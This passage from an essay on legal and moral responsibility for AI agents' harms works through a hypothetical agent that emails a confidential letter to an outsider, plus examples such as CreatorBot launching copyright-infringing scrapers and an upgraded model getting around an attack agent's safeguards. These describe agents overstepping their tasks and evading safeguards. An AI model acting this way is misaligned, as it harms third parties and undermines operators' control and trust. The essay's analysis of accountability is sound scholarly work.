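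TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. It also reports that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the autonomy defence, and its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The law's practical effect may therefore be modest. The law creates no new duty, so the builder would still have to prove that the surveyors were careless and that this cost him the contract. It also doesn't clearly cover a company that supplies only an ordinary email tool, because that company has not developed, modified or used AI. Such a company will usually have better defences anyway.

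A proposal in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) keeps part of the intervening-cause argument, but would benefit users and not developers. Yao compares an agent that abandons its user's goal to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for going off on one's own business. An employer generally doesn't have to pay for harm an employee causes on a frolic. By analogy, Yao argues, the user's liability should end when an agent substitutes a new goal, and the developer should be strictly liable for a defective design.

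The surveyors' agent wasn't on a frolic in this sense, because its steps connect the email to the bookkeeper's goal. The builder owed money and the housing association owed the builder money, so the agent asked the housing association to pay. The frolic rule is also a limited analogy, because it concerns when an employer must pay for somebody else's wrong and doesn't excuse the employer's own carelessness. If a manager carelessly gives an agent an unrestricted email account, she is responsible for that even if the agent later departs from its task. Yao seems to accept this for operators, since he makes their liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

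### Tracing fault through the agent

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer courts a method for looking past the agent's choice to the human choices that shaped it. The method treats the goals the agent was built to pursue as evidence of the purpose of the people behind it, what it could predict as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of the care they took.

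They then draw a graph whose nodes are people, companies and AI agents, and whose arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow is labeled with the type of influence, such as "control prompt", and weighted heavy, moderate or light based on the three features. The AI agents can't be liable, so the graph is meant to trace liability back through them to a person or company.

In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang suppose that the developer rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, that its own testers had reported the copying, that the agent's logs contained warnings about infringement, and that the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. They give the developer's arrow a heavy weight. The user's weight depends on the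 scenario:

| Scenario | What the user asked for | User's weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive user | A report on trends in renewable energy | Light | Attention falls on the developer |
| Malicious user, whom they call "sophisticated" | A summary of a competitor's private research, bypassing its access restrictions | Heavy | The user's act may break the chain, though the developer may still share liability |

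On one view, CreatorBot's decision to launch the ScraperBots is the risk that the developer created, so it is not an intervening cause. The malicious user can break the causal chain because he is a person who intends the harm. This is a good reply to the argument that the agent's choice breaks the link to the humans, and it fits Moore's conditions.

However, the reply is only as strong as the evidence of fault behind it. Without the reports, the warnings and the poor safeguard, the developer's arrow would also have a low weight, and the graph would no longer single anyone out. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge in a footnote that their framework doesn't address factual causation. The weights therefore measure culpability, but a juror could easily mistake a thick arrow for a strong cause.

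Their account of foresight is also too broad. They argue that a developer who trains a model on text describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. A large language model's training text describes nearly every risk anyone has written about, so this principle would make almost any harm foreseeable to its developer. A logged warning about a particular action is much better evidence of foresight.

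CreatorBot has no separate operator, which makes the example simpler than the surveyors' case. One of the real accidents in the paper is also simpler. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi made by Cruise. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had designed the system that made the choice, so almost everything on the graph leads to one company. The surveyors' case would need separate arrows from the developer, the email supplier, the manager and the bookkeeper. The supplier's and the bookkeeper's arrows would probably have little weight. The weight of the manager's would depend on what she knew about such agents and whether she had an easy way to restrict the email account, which the graph doesn't show.

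### Tools as promises

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts by treating the model, the agent software and the tools as separate services that make promises to one another. A promise here is any signal of what something will do, so the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open the door. The basic rule is that a party can make promises only about its own behaviour.

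From this he derives what he calls the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives an offer can accept or refuse it, so responsibility for relying on the offer lies with the receiver. Burgess compares this to a ball game, in which the catcher, and not the thrower, determines whether the ball is caught. In the surveyors' case, the principle works out as follows:

1. The model promises to reply to requests with text, and it proposes an email to the housing association.
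2. The agent software receives the proposal and is responsible for acting on it, because it could have rejected it.
3. The email tool promises to deliver messages, and it keeps that promise.
4. The firm owns the agent and has ultimate responsibility for it. The bookkeeper is responsible for choosing to use the service at all.

On this account, the email supplier is responsible for serious bugs and for failing to do what it advertised, but not for the letter, which seems right. The account also explains why connecting a tool is more than a background condition. An operator who accepts a general-purpose service takes on the job of deciding what it's for.

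The step from the agent to its owner is less secure. Burgess holds that things that make autonomous decisions are responsible for their own choices, and he suggests extending responsibility to AI agents where tracing it to humans becomes impractical. The Downstream Principle by itself would therefore trace responsibility no further than the agent, much as the intervening-cause argument does. To hold the surveyors responsible, he also needs the principle that owners are responsible for what they own. Many people would accept that principle, but it isn't a fact about who accepted which promise.

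The account also works better between businesses than for outsiders. Burgess notes that users typically agree to use tools at their own risk. The builder agreed to no such terms and accepted no service from the agent, so an agreement between the surveyors and the email supplier can't determine what either owes him. Burgess also makes the agent responsible for rejecting a tool's false results, but the receiver is not always in a good position to do so. Most of the models in the earlier tests readily adopted outside code with hidden malicious functions. Someone who deliberately hides such a function has deceived the receiver, and it would be strange if that deception shifted responsibility to the receiver.

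### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The arguments so far treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a scale. A party whose act was not a cause of the outcome scores 0. For anyone else,

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's act became decisive. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, the result would have been different if any one of the winner's supporters had switched, so $k = 0$ and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before a given vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

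Suppose the surveyors' agent could send the letter only because the supplier provided an email tool, the manager connected it and the bookkeeper set the task. Without any one of these acts, there would have been no letter, so $k = 0$ and each party scores 1. Because the scores add up to 3, they aren't shares of a fixed total, and a court couldn't use them directly to divide compensation.

Now suppose the agent sends the letter twice, once with the email tool and once with a messaging service from another supplier, and either copy alone would have lost the builder the contract. Removing only the email tool would not save the contract. If we first remove the messaging service, the email tool becomes decisive, so $k = 1$ and each supplier scores 1/2. If the agent had sent ten copies through ten different suppliers' services, each supplier would score 1/10. If the messaging service had been available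 but the agent had never used it, its supplier would score 0, because the service would have contributed nothing to the harm.

Responsibility in this sense depends on what happened, whatever the parties believed. To measure blame, Chockler and Halpern take the average of the party's responsibility over the situations that the party thought possible, weighted by how likely the party thought each one:

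$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_i p_i \, r_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the party gave to situation $i$, and $r_i$ is the party's degree of responsibility in it. Suppose that these were the manager's beliefs just before she connected the email account:

| What she thought the agent might do | Probability | Her responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing confidential to outsiders | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
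| Send a confidential letter by email only | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Send it by email and also through a website's contact form | 0.02 | 1/2 | 0.01 |

Her degree of blame is 0.09. If the vendor had warned her and she had changed her probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, her degree of blame would be 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. Her act and the harm are the same in both cases, and only her beliefs differ.

The blame formula explains why a warning matters, but it lets people avoid blame by not thinking about the risks. A manager who never considered that the agent might write to an outsider gave the last two situations a probability of 0, so her degree of blame is 0. We could get a more sensible answer by using the probabilities a careful manager would have had, but only because that brings in a standard of care from outside the formula.

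Neither measure considers duties. The builder's decision to confide in his surveyors was also necessary for the harm, so he scores 1 for responsibility, the same as the manager. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a more refined definition of causation that considers what is normal or typical, because this is known to affect what people call a cause. It's normal to write to one's surveyors in confidence, so the refinement may help distinguish the builder from the manager. It would help less once every office has an agent with an unrestricted email account, since what the manager did would then be normal too, however unwise.

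The number of interchangeable tools also affects the scores in a way that has little to do with fault. A supplier's responsibility score falls from 1 to 1/2 when the agent sends a second copy through another company's service, even though the supplier has done nothing differently. The measures are much better for showing exactly how a harm depended on several acts than for deciding who should be held responsible for it.

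### Proving what made the difference

All these methods require evidence about what the agent did and what it would have done otherwise. A good log records every text the scaffolding gave the model and every tool request, permission check and result. Yao proposes that courts treat this log as the main evidence in cases about agents. If records are missing, courts could hold this against whoever controlled the logging. That seems fair to the builder, who has no access to the system. But if a small firm bought a finished agent, the vendor may have decided what the system records, so a court should check this before it holds missing records against the firm.

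A log shows what happened, and causation also depends on what would have happened. Moore describes a case in which a sailor fell overboard and drowned when there was no life preserver to throw him. Would anyone have thought to use one, and thrown it near enough in time? Nobody could rerun the accident to find out. With an agent, investigators can sometimes do so. They restore the agent to its state before the task, connect it to simulated tools so that no real messages go out, change one setting, and run the task again. Since a model's output varies by chance, they need to do this many times. Suppose that they got these results:

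| Setting | Replays out of 100 in which the letter goes to the housing association |
|---|---|
| As it was | 30 |
| Email limited to the client's own address | 0 |
| "By Friday" removed from the task | 28 |
| A rival developer's model | 12 |

The unrestricted email account was necessary in every run. The deadline made no difference that we could distinguish from chance. The choice of model mattered in some runs. If we assume that the rival's model sends the letter only in runs where the original would have sent it too, 18 of the 30 letters, or 60%, depended on the developer's model. That would be enough for a civil court that requires a fact to be more likely than not, but far from enough for a criminal conviction. Moore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that courts facing this kind of uncertainty sometimes consider whether the harm would have been as likely without the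 defendant's act. Replay is a good way to measure how much the act changed that likelihood.

Replay is harder with a self-improving agent. By the time the builder complains, the agent may have rewritten its tools and added to its memory, so investigators need a copy of both from the day of the email. The web pages the agent read may also have changed, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Saving the agent's state before each task makes a later investigation possible. Without that record, the operator may be unable to show that a setting was harmless.

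Long logs are also tedious to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier and are little guide to how well current models would do. Even a perfect method of this kind would identify only a software component and a step, and someone would still have to work out which person's choice explained the error.

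The easiest evidence to obtain is the agent's own explanation. The log might contain the sentence "I will contact the housing association because it is likely to pay promptly." But a model produces this sentence the same way it produces any other text, and the sentence may leave out what actually affected the choice. The two small models that Wang tested strongly preferred the first of two tools with identical listings. If one of them had cited the tool's features as its reason, that wouldn't have explained the preference, because the other tool had the same features. An explanation requested after the event is even weaker evidence, since the model may be constructing a plausible story from the log.

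Investigators can test whether a stated reason affected the agent's choice by replaying the decision. For example, they could remove the information that the housing association pays promptly and see whether the agent still writes to it. Even if a stated reason had no effect on the choice, it can be evidence about the humans. If the words "this letter appears to be confidential" had appeared in the log several times before, and the manager had read them and left the settings alone, she could hardly claim that she had no warning of the email to the housing association.

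## Control, knowledge and the argument that nobody is to blame

Suppose the replays show that the letter would not have reached the housing association if the office manager had restricted the email account. That makes her a cause of the builder's loss. It is harder to say whether he can fairly blame her, because she didn't write the letter, didn't choose where it went, and learned of it only when he complained.

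### Two conditions of blame

Two of the usual conditions for blame are that a person had control over what they did and knew what they were doing. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Both conditions are hard to apply to the people around an agent.

But people can be at fault for lacking control or knowledge. The driver has no excuse if he ignored a warning light for a month. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes another driver, who causes an accident because she doesn't know she has to stop at a red light. Knowing this was part of her role as a driver, so we still blame her. The knowledge condition therefore covers what someone should have known as well as what they knew.

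With an agent, we also have to ask what the person controlled and knew. The manager controlled whether the agent could write to strangers, but not whether it wrote to this one. She may have known that agents sometimes send files to the wrong people without expecting hers to send this letter. Most of the disagreement about blame is over whether controlling the settings and knowing the general risk is enough, or whether a person must control and foresee the particular act.

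### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and in this way the manufacturer hands control over to her. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, we hold him responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias thinks that learning machines don't fit this pattern:

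1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, depending on what it encounters there.
3. The manufacturer and the operator therefore can't predict or control some of the particular things it does.
4. So it is unfair to blame either of them for those things, and nobody else had more control.
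5. Society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm they cause.

A responsibility gap is a harm of this sort, where something seems to call for blame but no human fairly deserves it.

Matthias illustrates the argument with two versions of an accident on Mars. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would blame nobody, and society would bear the cost. In the other, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these to judge the ground ahead. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly implemented. The vehicle's decision depended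 partly on pictures it took after landing.

A learning elevator in an office tower raises the same problem. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but can't predict what it will do on a given morning.

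Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. In another footnote, he argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because we can know that 97% of elevators perform almost perfectly without knowing what this one will do. Critics have concentrated on both points.

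In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and in any case they can't control a machine that learns, just as parents can't control children who have left home. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but the aircraft chose the target. The aircraft can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who can make his own decisions but isn't mature enough to answer for them.

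Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, whereas Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy autonomous weapons, because in a just war someone must be answerable for every death. Sparrow limits his argument to weapons that really choose their own targets. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, using it may be close enough to firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He admits he can't say exactly what such a choice consists in. Unless someone can explain that, the surveyors' manager is in much the same position as the artillery officer.

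### Blaming people for giving up control

One objection to Matthias's argument is that we often blame people for things they couldn't control at the time, if they knowingly put themselves in that position. This is called tracing, because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. In the Cambridge handbook's example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and decided to drive anyway. If tracing is right, the first premise of Matthias's argument is false.

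The same reasoning applies to the manager. She only needed to foresee that the agent might send a file to the wrong person, whether or not she could have predicted the letter to the housing association.

However, the chapter goes too far in claiming that anyone who takes a risk is responsible for the result. Every driver takes a risk, and we don't blame a careful one when a child runs out from behind a van. The chapter also names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprit if the car hits someone, even though she may be no better able to judge its software than a bus passenger is to judge the driver's eyesight. Köhler (2020) is more careful in *Instrumental Robots*. He thinks blame depends on how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and whether everyone took the precautions their role required.

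Matthias could reply that the manager had only statistical knowledge. But a drunk driver also has only statistical knowledge. He can't predict which cyclist he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, and nobody accepts this as an excuse.

A better reply is that tracing leads us to blame her for the wrong thing. Suppose two managers choose identical settings, but only one of their agents sends a confidential letter to a stranger. The managers were equally careless, so if we blame them only for their carelessness, we must blame them equally, and the builder's loss adds nothing to the blame. Part of the harm still seems unaccounted for. But the same is true when two drunk drivers take the same road home and only one hits a cyclist. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and they were discussing it long before there were learning machines.

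Tracing doesn't cover every case. According to the handbook chapter, there may be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

### Supervision and the power to stop

Another objection targets the claim that people lack control over the machine. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose argument Köhler discusses, points out that automated cars and weapons pursue goals that people give them, and that people supervise them and can stop or change them. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child may do most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery and supervises it.

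Köhler agrees that people are responsible but rejects the idea that they and the machine are working together. People who act together have to share a plan, and each has to intend that they carry it out together. Current AI systems probably can't do this. He suggests that we use such systems as instruments, the way police officers use attack dogs. A dog also acts by itself and can surprise its handler, and we already have rules about what the handler must do.

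To find the responsible person, Nyholm asks who can start, take over or stop the machine, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands how it works. At the surveyors' office, the manager can change the settings, the bookkeeper is best placed to watch the agent, and the vendor and developer understand it best. A supervisor has full control only if she can notice a problem, understand it and stop it in time.

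Defenders of the gap doubt that this kind of supervision will last. Sparrow argues that the reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons for removing human approval, since a person is too slow for some kinds of combat and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a person who makes the final decision may rely on a computer's account of what she is looking at. Matthias adds that a machine is often useful because no expert is available to check it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist.

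Speed is a weaker excuse in an office than in air combat. A reminder about an overdue invoice can wait ten minutes for someone to read it. If the surveyors removed the approval step to save those ten minutes, they gave up control voluntarily, so tracing applies. The excuse is better for someone who took over an agent that performs thousands of actions a day and has no practical way to review them, although she could still ask for the agent to do less.

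### Accidents, negligence and what is left over

Köhler also denies that there is a gap in the remaining cases. He distinguishes two ways an agent may be unpredictable. If nobody can predict how an armed robot will carry out a task, sending it into battle is reckless, and its unpredictability is a reason to blame whoever sent it. If an agent is generally reliable but might occasionally fail, its users are in the same position as people who use any other instrument that carries some risk. When the risk was small and everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident. We don't usually look for somebody to blame for an accident, so the absence of a culprit is not a gap in responsibility.

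An article on AIhub makes the related complaint that explaining a failure by a system's autonomy draws attention away from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment.

In reply to the claim about accidents, Sparrow accepts that they happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible, but he argues that a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible is different. This reply faces a dilemma. If an agent regularly causes a certain kind of harm, people can foresee it and deserve blame if they keep using the agent without precautions. If the agent rarely causes it, the harm looks like an accident.

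Suppose a million small firms each run an agent, and each firm has a one in 10,000 chance per year of badly harming an outsider. A manager might reasonably accept a risk that small. But across all the firms there will be about 100 victims a year, and everybody who reads the statistics will know this in advance. The 100 managers may all have been careful. Allowing the million agents was a collective decision, so the victims have a strong claim to compensation even if nobody in particular is to blame.

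The handbook chapter argues that even a real responsibility gap might not matter much. Blame is meant to prevent further harm and show respect for victims, but there are other ways to do both. A programmer can repair a system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without naming a culprit. But somebody still has to decide to pay the programmer, and a firm that never expects blame has less reason to do so.

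### Whether self-improvement strengthens the argument

Matthias considers machines that change their own programs. He argues that in genetic programming, where variation and selection produce the software, the programmer loses even the little control she has over an ordinary learning system. A self-improving agent seems to take this loss of control further. The manager approved the agent she installed in January, but by June it may have new tools, new memories and revised instructions.

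Self-improvement makes it harder to predict particular acts. It also weakens tracing, because in January she could foresee less about what the agent would be doing in June. But turning on self-improvement is a choice to accept more unpredictability, and by Köhler's reasoning this calls for greater care. She has a better excuse if the agent writes its own tools by default and the vendor never mentioned it. Then the vendor is more to blame, since Köhler thinks sellers of such instruments must tell buyers about the risks.

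Some kinds of self-improvement are easier to inspect than the learning machines that worried Matthias. He contrasts neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read directly, with older symbolic systems, whose rules a programmer can read and correct. An agent's new tools are scripts and its memories are mostly text, so they resemble the symbolic systems in this respect, though changes to the model's weights do not. Reading the scripts isn't enough by itself, since an agent can use a sound tool carelessly. Still, the scripts and memories give the operator a source of knowledge that Matthias thought learning machines would take away.

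Self-improvement also changes when the operator exercises control. After her decision in January, the manager can still read the list of new tools in March, delete half of them, or go back to the January version. If she does nothing for a year, we can blame her for the neglect, even if her original decision was reasonable. We can similarly blame someone who buys a small puppy and keeps it behind the same low fence after it has grown.

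### Control and knowledge on the four routes

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control is useful here too, because different parties often have them on the four routes to an unspecified capability.

| Route | Who has control | Who has knowledge |
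|---|---|---|
| Unexpected use of a supplied tool, such as excessive refunds | The operator can cap refunds or stop the agent from learning from ratings | The operator can guess that customers reward generosity, but weeks of good behaviour may hide the problem |
| Combination of supplied tools | The operator decides which tools to give one agent | The operator can see that one tool reads files and another sends them; each supplier knows only its own tool |
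| Adoption of an outside tool | The operator can forbid installation; the publisher decides what the code contains | The publisher knows about any function he hid; the operator knows only that some public code is malicious |
| A tool the agent wrote | Whoever decides if new tools need approval, which may be the operator or the vendor | Possibly nobody, if the flaw matters only when the agent reuses the tool on different data |

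The operator has the weakest excuse when the agent combines supplied tools, as happened at the surveyors' office. The manager chose the tools, and she didn't need technical expertise to see that an agent with access to files and email could email the files.

When an outside tool is malicious, its publisher is to blame because he has both control and knowledge, even if he is impossible to find. The operator may also be at fault for letting the agent install whatever it found.

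Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame is strongest when the agent wrote the tool itself. Someone may have reviewed the tool competently when it was new, and the later task may have looked harmless. Even then, whoever allowed the agent to reuse old tools without another review had some control. Whether that person should have foreseen the failure depends on how well known this kind of failure was at the time.

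The bookkeeper has little control or knowledge in any of the routes. The developer can test its model for common failures, but it can't test what the model will do with this particular letter.

### The position of the tool supplier

A supplier of a general-purpose tool, such as an email service, knows that some customers will misuse it, but that knowledge isn't enough for blame, just as it isn't for people who sell kitchen knives. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue by analogy with people who act through a representative that whoever delegates a task to an autonomous system remains responsible for what it foreseeably does. They assume that the model contains no secret access route and the tool no hidden malicious instructions. Even an honest supplier can share the blame if it leaves the operator without a reasonable means of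 control. If the surveyors' email tool had no setting to restrict recipients, the manager could have prevented the letter only by doing without the tool or finding a different one.

Tools built for attack need a different standard. Happe and colleagues write about penetration testing, in which security experts break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Suppliers of older tools could list what each tool did, and a supplier who had written a program to exploit one flaw could warn the owner of the affected software and wait for a repair before publishing the program. A supplier can do neither with an agent that looks for flaws on its own in any system it is pointed at. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students how to break in.

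Here the supplier can easily foresee the kind of harm, because it is the tool's ordinary function applied to the wrong target. Happe and colleagues derive from the principle of doing no harm a test that a supplier should withhold a tool if it helps attackers significantly more than defenders. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a tradition among security researchers of publishing everything to force defenders to act. Withholding a tool also hurts organizations that can't afford human testers and could use a cheap agent instead.

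Requiring a person to approve each action prevents honest users from attacking the wrong system by mistake, but it doesn't stop a criminal, who will approve the attack. The supplier's most effective control is therefore over who gets the tool. If the supplier puts the code online for anyone to download, it loses this control for good, and its responsibility is traced back to its decision to publish.

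Happe and colleagues test the limits of this with a thought experiment:

1. A supplier builds an attack agent with the best available safeguards, which keep it from attacking systems outside its assigned targets.
2. Later, the user replaces the model behind it, or the model's provider upgrades it. The rest of the tool stays the same.
3. The new model is more capable and gets around the safeguards.
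4. When the supplier built the tool, nobody could reasonably have anticipated either the new capability or the way around the safeguards.

They conclude that blaming the supplier would mean "backdating accountability" to a time when the supplier had neither the knowledge nor the control that blame requires. The supplier is still a cause of the harm and may have duties because of its role.

The conclusion follows from the fourth step, but that step is hard to believe of an attack agent released in 2026. Happe and colleagues themselves report that one existing attack agent, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with a new generation of models that appeared around November 2025. A supplier who lets customers change the model should expect a much stronger one to appear, even without being able to guess how it will get around the safeguards. The supplier could allow only models it has tested,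 or make the agent stop when it detects an unfamiliar one. Customers could remove such a check from downloaded code, but that would be their own deliberate choice.

Who replaced the model also matters. A user who installs a new model knows about the change and can test the model first. If the provider upgrades the model without notice, the user may know no more about the change than the tool supplier does, and the provider is the most accountable.

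A supplier that knows a particular customer plans to use its tool dangerously is in a third position, even if the tool is ordinary. For example, a payment service might let software send any amount to any account, and a customer might write on the application form that its agent will run all night and that nobody will review the payments. The service then knows about a specific danger and can easily reduce it, perhaps with a spending limit or a delay on payments to new accounts. Köhler holds that someone who sells a potentially dangerous animal must train it properly, explain the risks, and make sure that the buyer can handle it. The payment service has similar duties to this customer, although it can't reasonably be expected to investigate everyone who opens an account. It also shouldn't be able to escape those duties by no longer asking customers how they will supervise their agents.

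### Blame that disappears and blame that lands on the wrong person

People can also go wrong when they divide blame among several parties. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described one such failure, which he called the problem of many hands, in which so many government officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was unstable, and the captain's cabin had no light to warn him. The chapter distinguishes this case from a responsibility gap because several people were to blame, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. The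 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as technology becomes more complex.

The surveyors' manager might say that the vendor should have included an approval step, and the vendor might say that the manager chose the permissions. Both may be right, since one party's blame doesn't necessarily reduce the other's. If two people push a parked car over a cliff, each is fully to blame. Relying on someone else is a good excuse only if there was reason to expect that person to deal with the problem. The vendor, for example, would need some evidence that its customers usually restrict the email account.

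The opposite failure is the moral crumple zone, in which people blame the nearest human, as they did Uber's safety driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming a person who had little control protects the technology and the company behind it.

An approval step can put someone in this position. Suppose the surveyors respond to the builder's complaint by having the bookkeeper approve everything the agent does. It makes 600 requests a day, and she has an hour to review them, or six seconds each. She can stop any request, so formally she has full control. But in six seconds she can't open an attachment and find out whether it is confidential. When the next letter goes astray, the log will show that she approved it. The manager who gave her this task had more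 control than she did, and could have worked out that she wouldn't have enough time to check each request.

Some replies to Matthias also run this risk. If we argue that there is no responsibility gap by pointing to the supervisor or the person in the car, we may only have found the most convenient human to blame. The two failures can also occur together, as when nobody in the vendor's departments is held responsible and the bookkeeper is blamed.

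The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility is meant for harms that result from many acts, each neither good nor bad in itself. As Happe and colleagues describe it, everyone who helped to cause the outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason for an exception. This deals with the problem of many hands, because nobody can reduce their own responsibility by pointing at someone else. It also makes the bookkeeper harder to single out, since the manager, vendor, developer and tool supplier are all fully responsible too.

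The objection is that the theory abandons both conditions of blame, control and knowledge. The builder helped cause his own loss by writing the letter, but blaming him for it, even provisionally, would be absurd. Happe and colleagues raise a similar doubt about tool-makers, who may have been unable to foresee or prevent the outcome.

Floridi's theory allows exceptions, and a lack of control or knowledge would be a natural reason for one. But if we excuse everyone who lacked either, we will blame the same people as before, and only the burden of proof will change. Normally the builder would have to show, using records he has never seen, that the manager or vendor had both control and knowledge, whereas under Floridi's default they would have to show that they lacked one or the other. This is a reasonable rule about who owes the builder an explanation, since the manager and vendor chose the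 settings and hold the logs, but it is too harsh as a rule about whom he may resent.

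## What an operator authorises by its settings and instructions

The office manager's settings show what she could have prevented and may also show what she agreed to, but these are separate matters. Permissions are technical settings, whereas authority is the operator's or user's consent to the agent acting for them in a certain way. The law infers that consent from what they said and did. The surveyors' agent had permission to write to the housing association, because its email tool accepted any address, but nothing the manager or the bookkeeper said suggests that they wanted it to.

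An agent can also have authority without permission. If the manager tells it to pay suppliers' invoices but never connects it to the firm's bank, she has authorised payments it can't make.

### Reading consent from settings

A permission can still be evidence of consent, because choosing a setting is an act by the operator. If the manager connects the bank account without a spending limit, switches off the approval step, and writes "deal with suppliers as you think best", she can hardly say later that she never agreed to an ordinary purchase of printer paper. The evidence is weaker if the broad setting was a default that she never saw, or if the vendor offered nothing narrower.

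| Operator's choice | Suggests broad consent | Suggests narrow consent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Look after our accounts" | "Remind clients whose invoices are 30 days late" |
| Standing instructions | "Use your own judgement" | "Write only to the client" |
| Tools | A payment service | A tool that drafts payments for a person to send |
| Credentials (the passwords and keys the agent uses) | The manager's own login | A separate account marked as automated |
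| Approval steps | The manager switched them off | A person approves each message to a new address |
| Right to change itself | The agent may rewrite its instructions and install tools | The agent may only propose changes |
| Monitoring | The manager reads about an action and lets it continue | She reads about it and corrects the agent |

An operator's settings can permit what its instructions forbid. If the standing instruction is "write only to the client" but the email tool accepts any address, the agent has permission to write to anyone but authority to write only to the client. The instruction is good evidence that the manager didn't consent to a letter to anyone else, though it doesn't show that the manager was careful in relying on an instruction alone.

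A self-improving agent can also change the instructions that serve as evidence of what its operator authorised. Suppose they read "write only to the client" in January and "contact anyone who can help" in June. The new line shows the manager's consent only if she wrote it, or read it and left it there. To find out, someone needs a record of who changed each line and when.

### Agency law and the choice of tool

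Agency law calls a person who acts for another an agent, and the person they act for a principal. I'll call the human agent a representative to avoid confusion with the software. The American rules below follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute that courts often cite.

Suppose the email to the housing association also offered a 10% discount on the builder's debt for payment by Friday.

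A representative has *actual authority* to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants him to do it. The manager might give it expressly by telling the agent to email reminders to clients. Actual authority can also be *implied*, and then it covers whatever is necessary or usual for the task. For example, the agent has implied authority to look up the builder's current address in the browser even if nobody mentioned browsers. Implied authority would normally cover choosing between two tools that do the same ordinary job, and probably writing a script to add up invoices. It wouldn't cover using a tool with a different kind of consequence, such as a service that publishes the names of debtors. Writing to a debtor's best customer isn't a usual way to collect a small debt either, and offering a discount normally requires somebody's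 approval.

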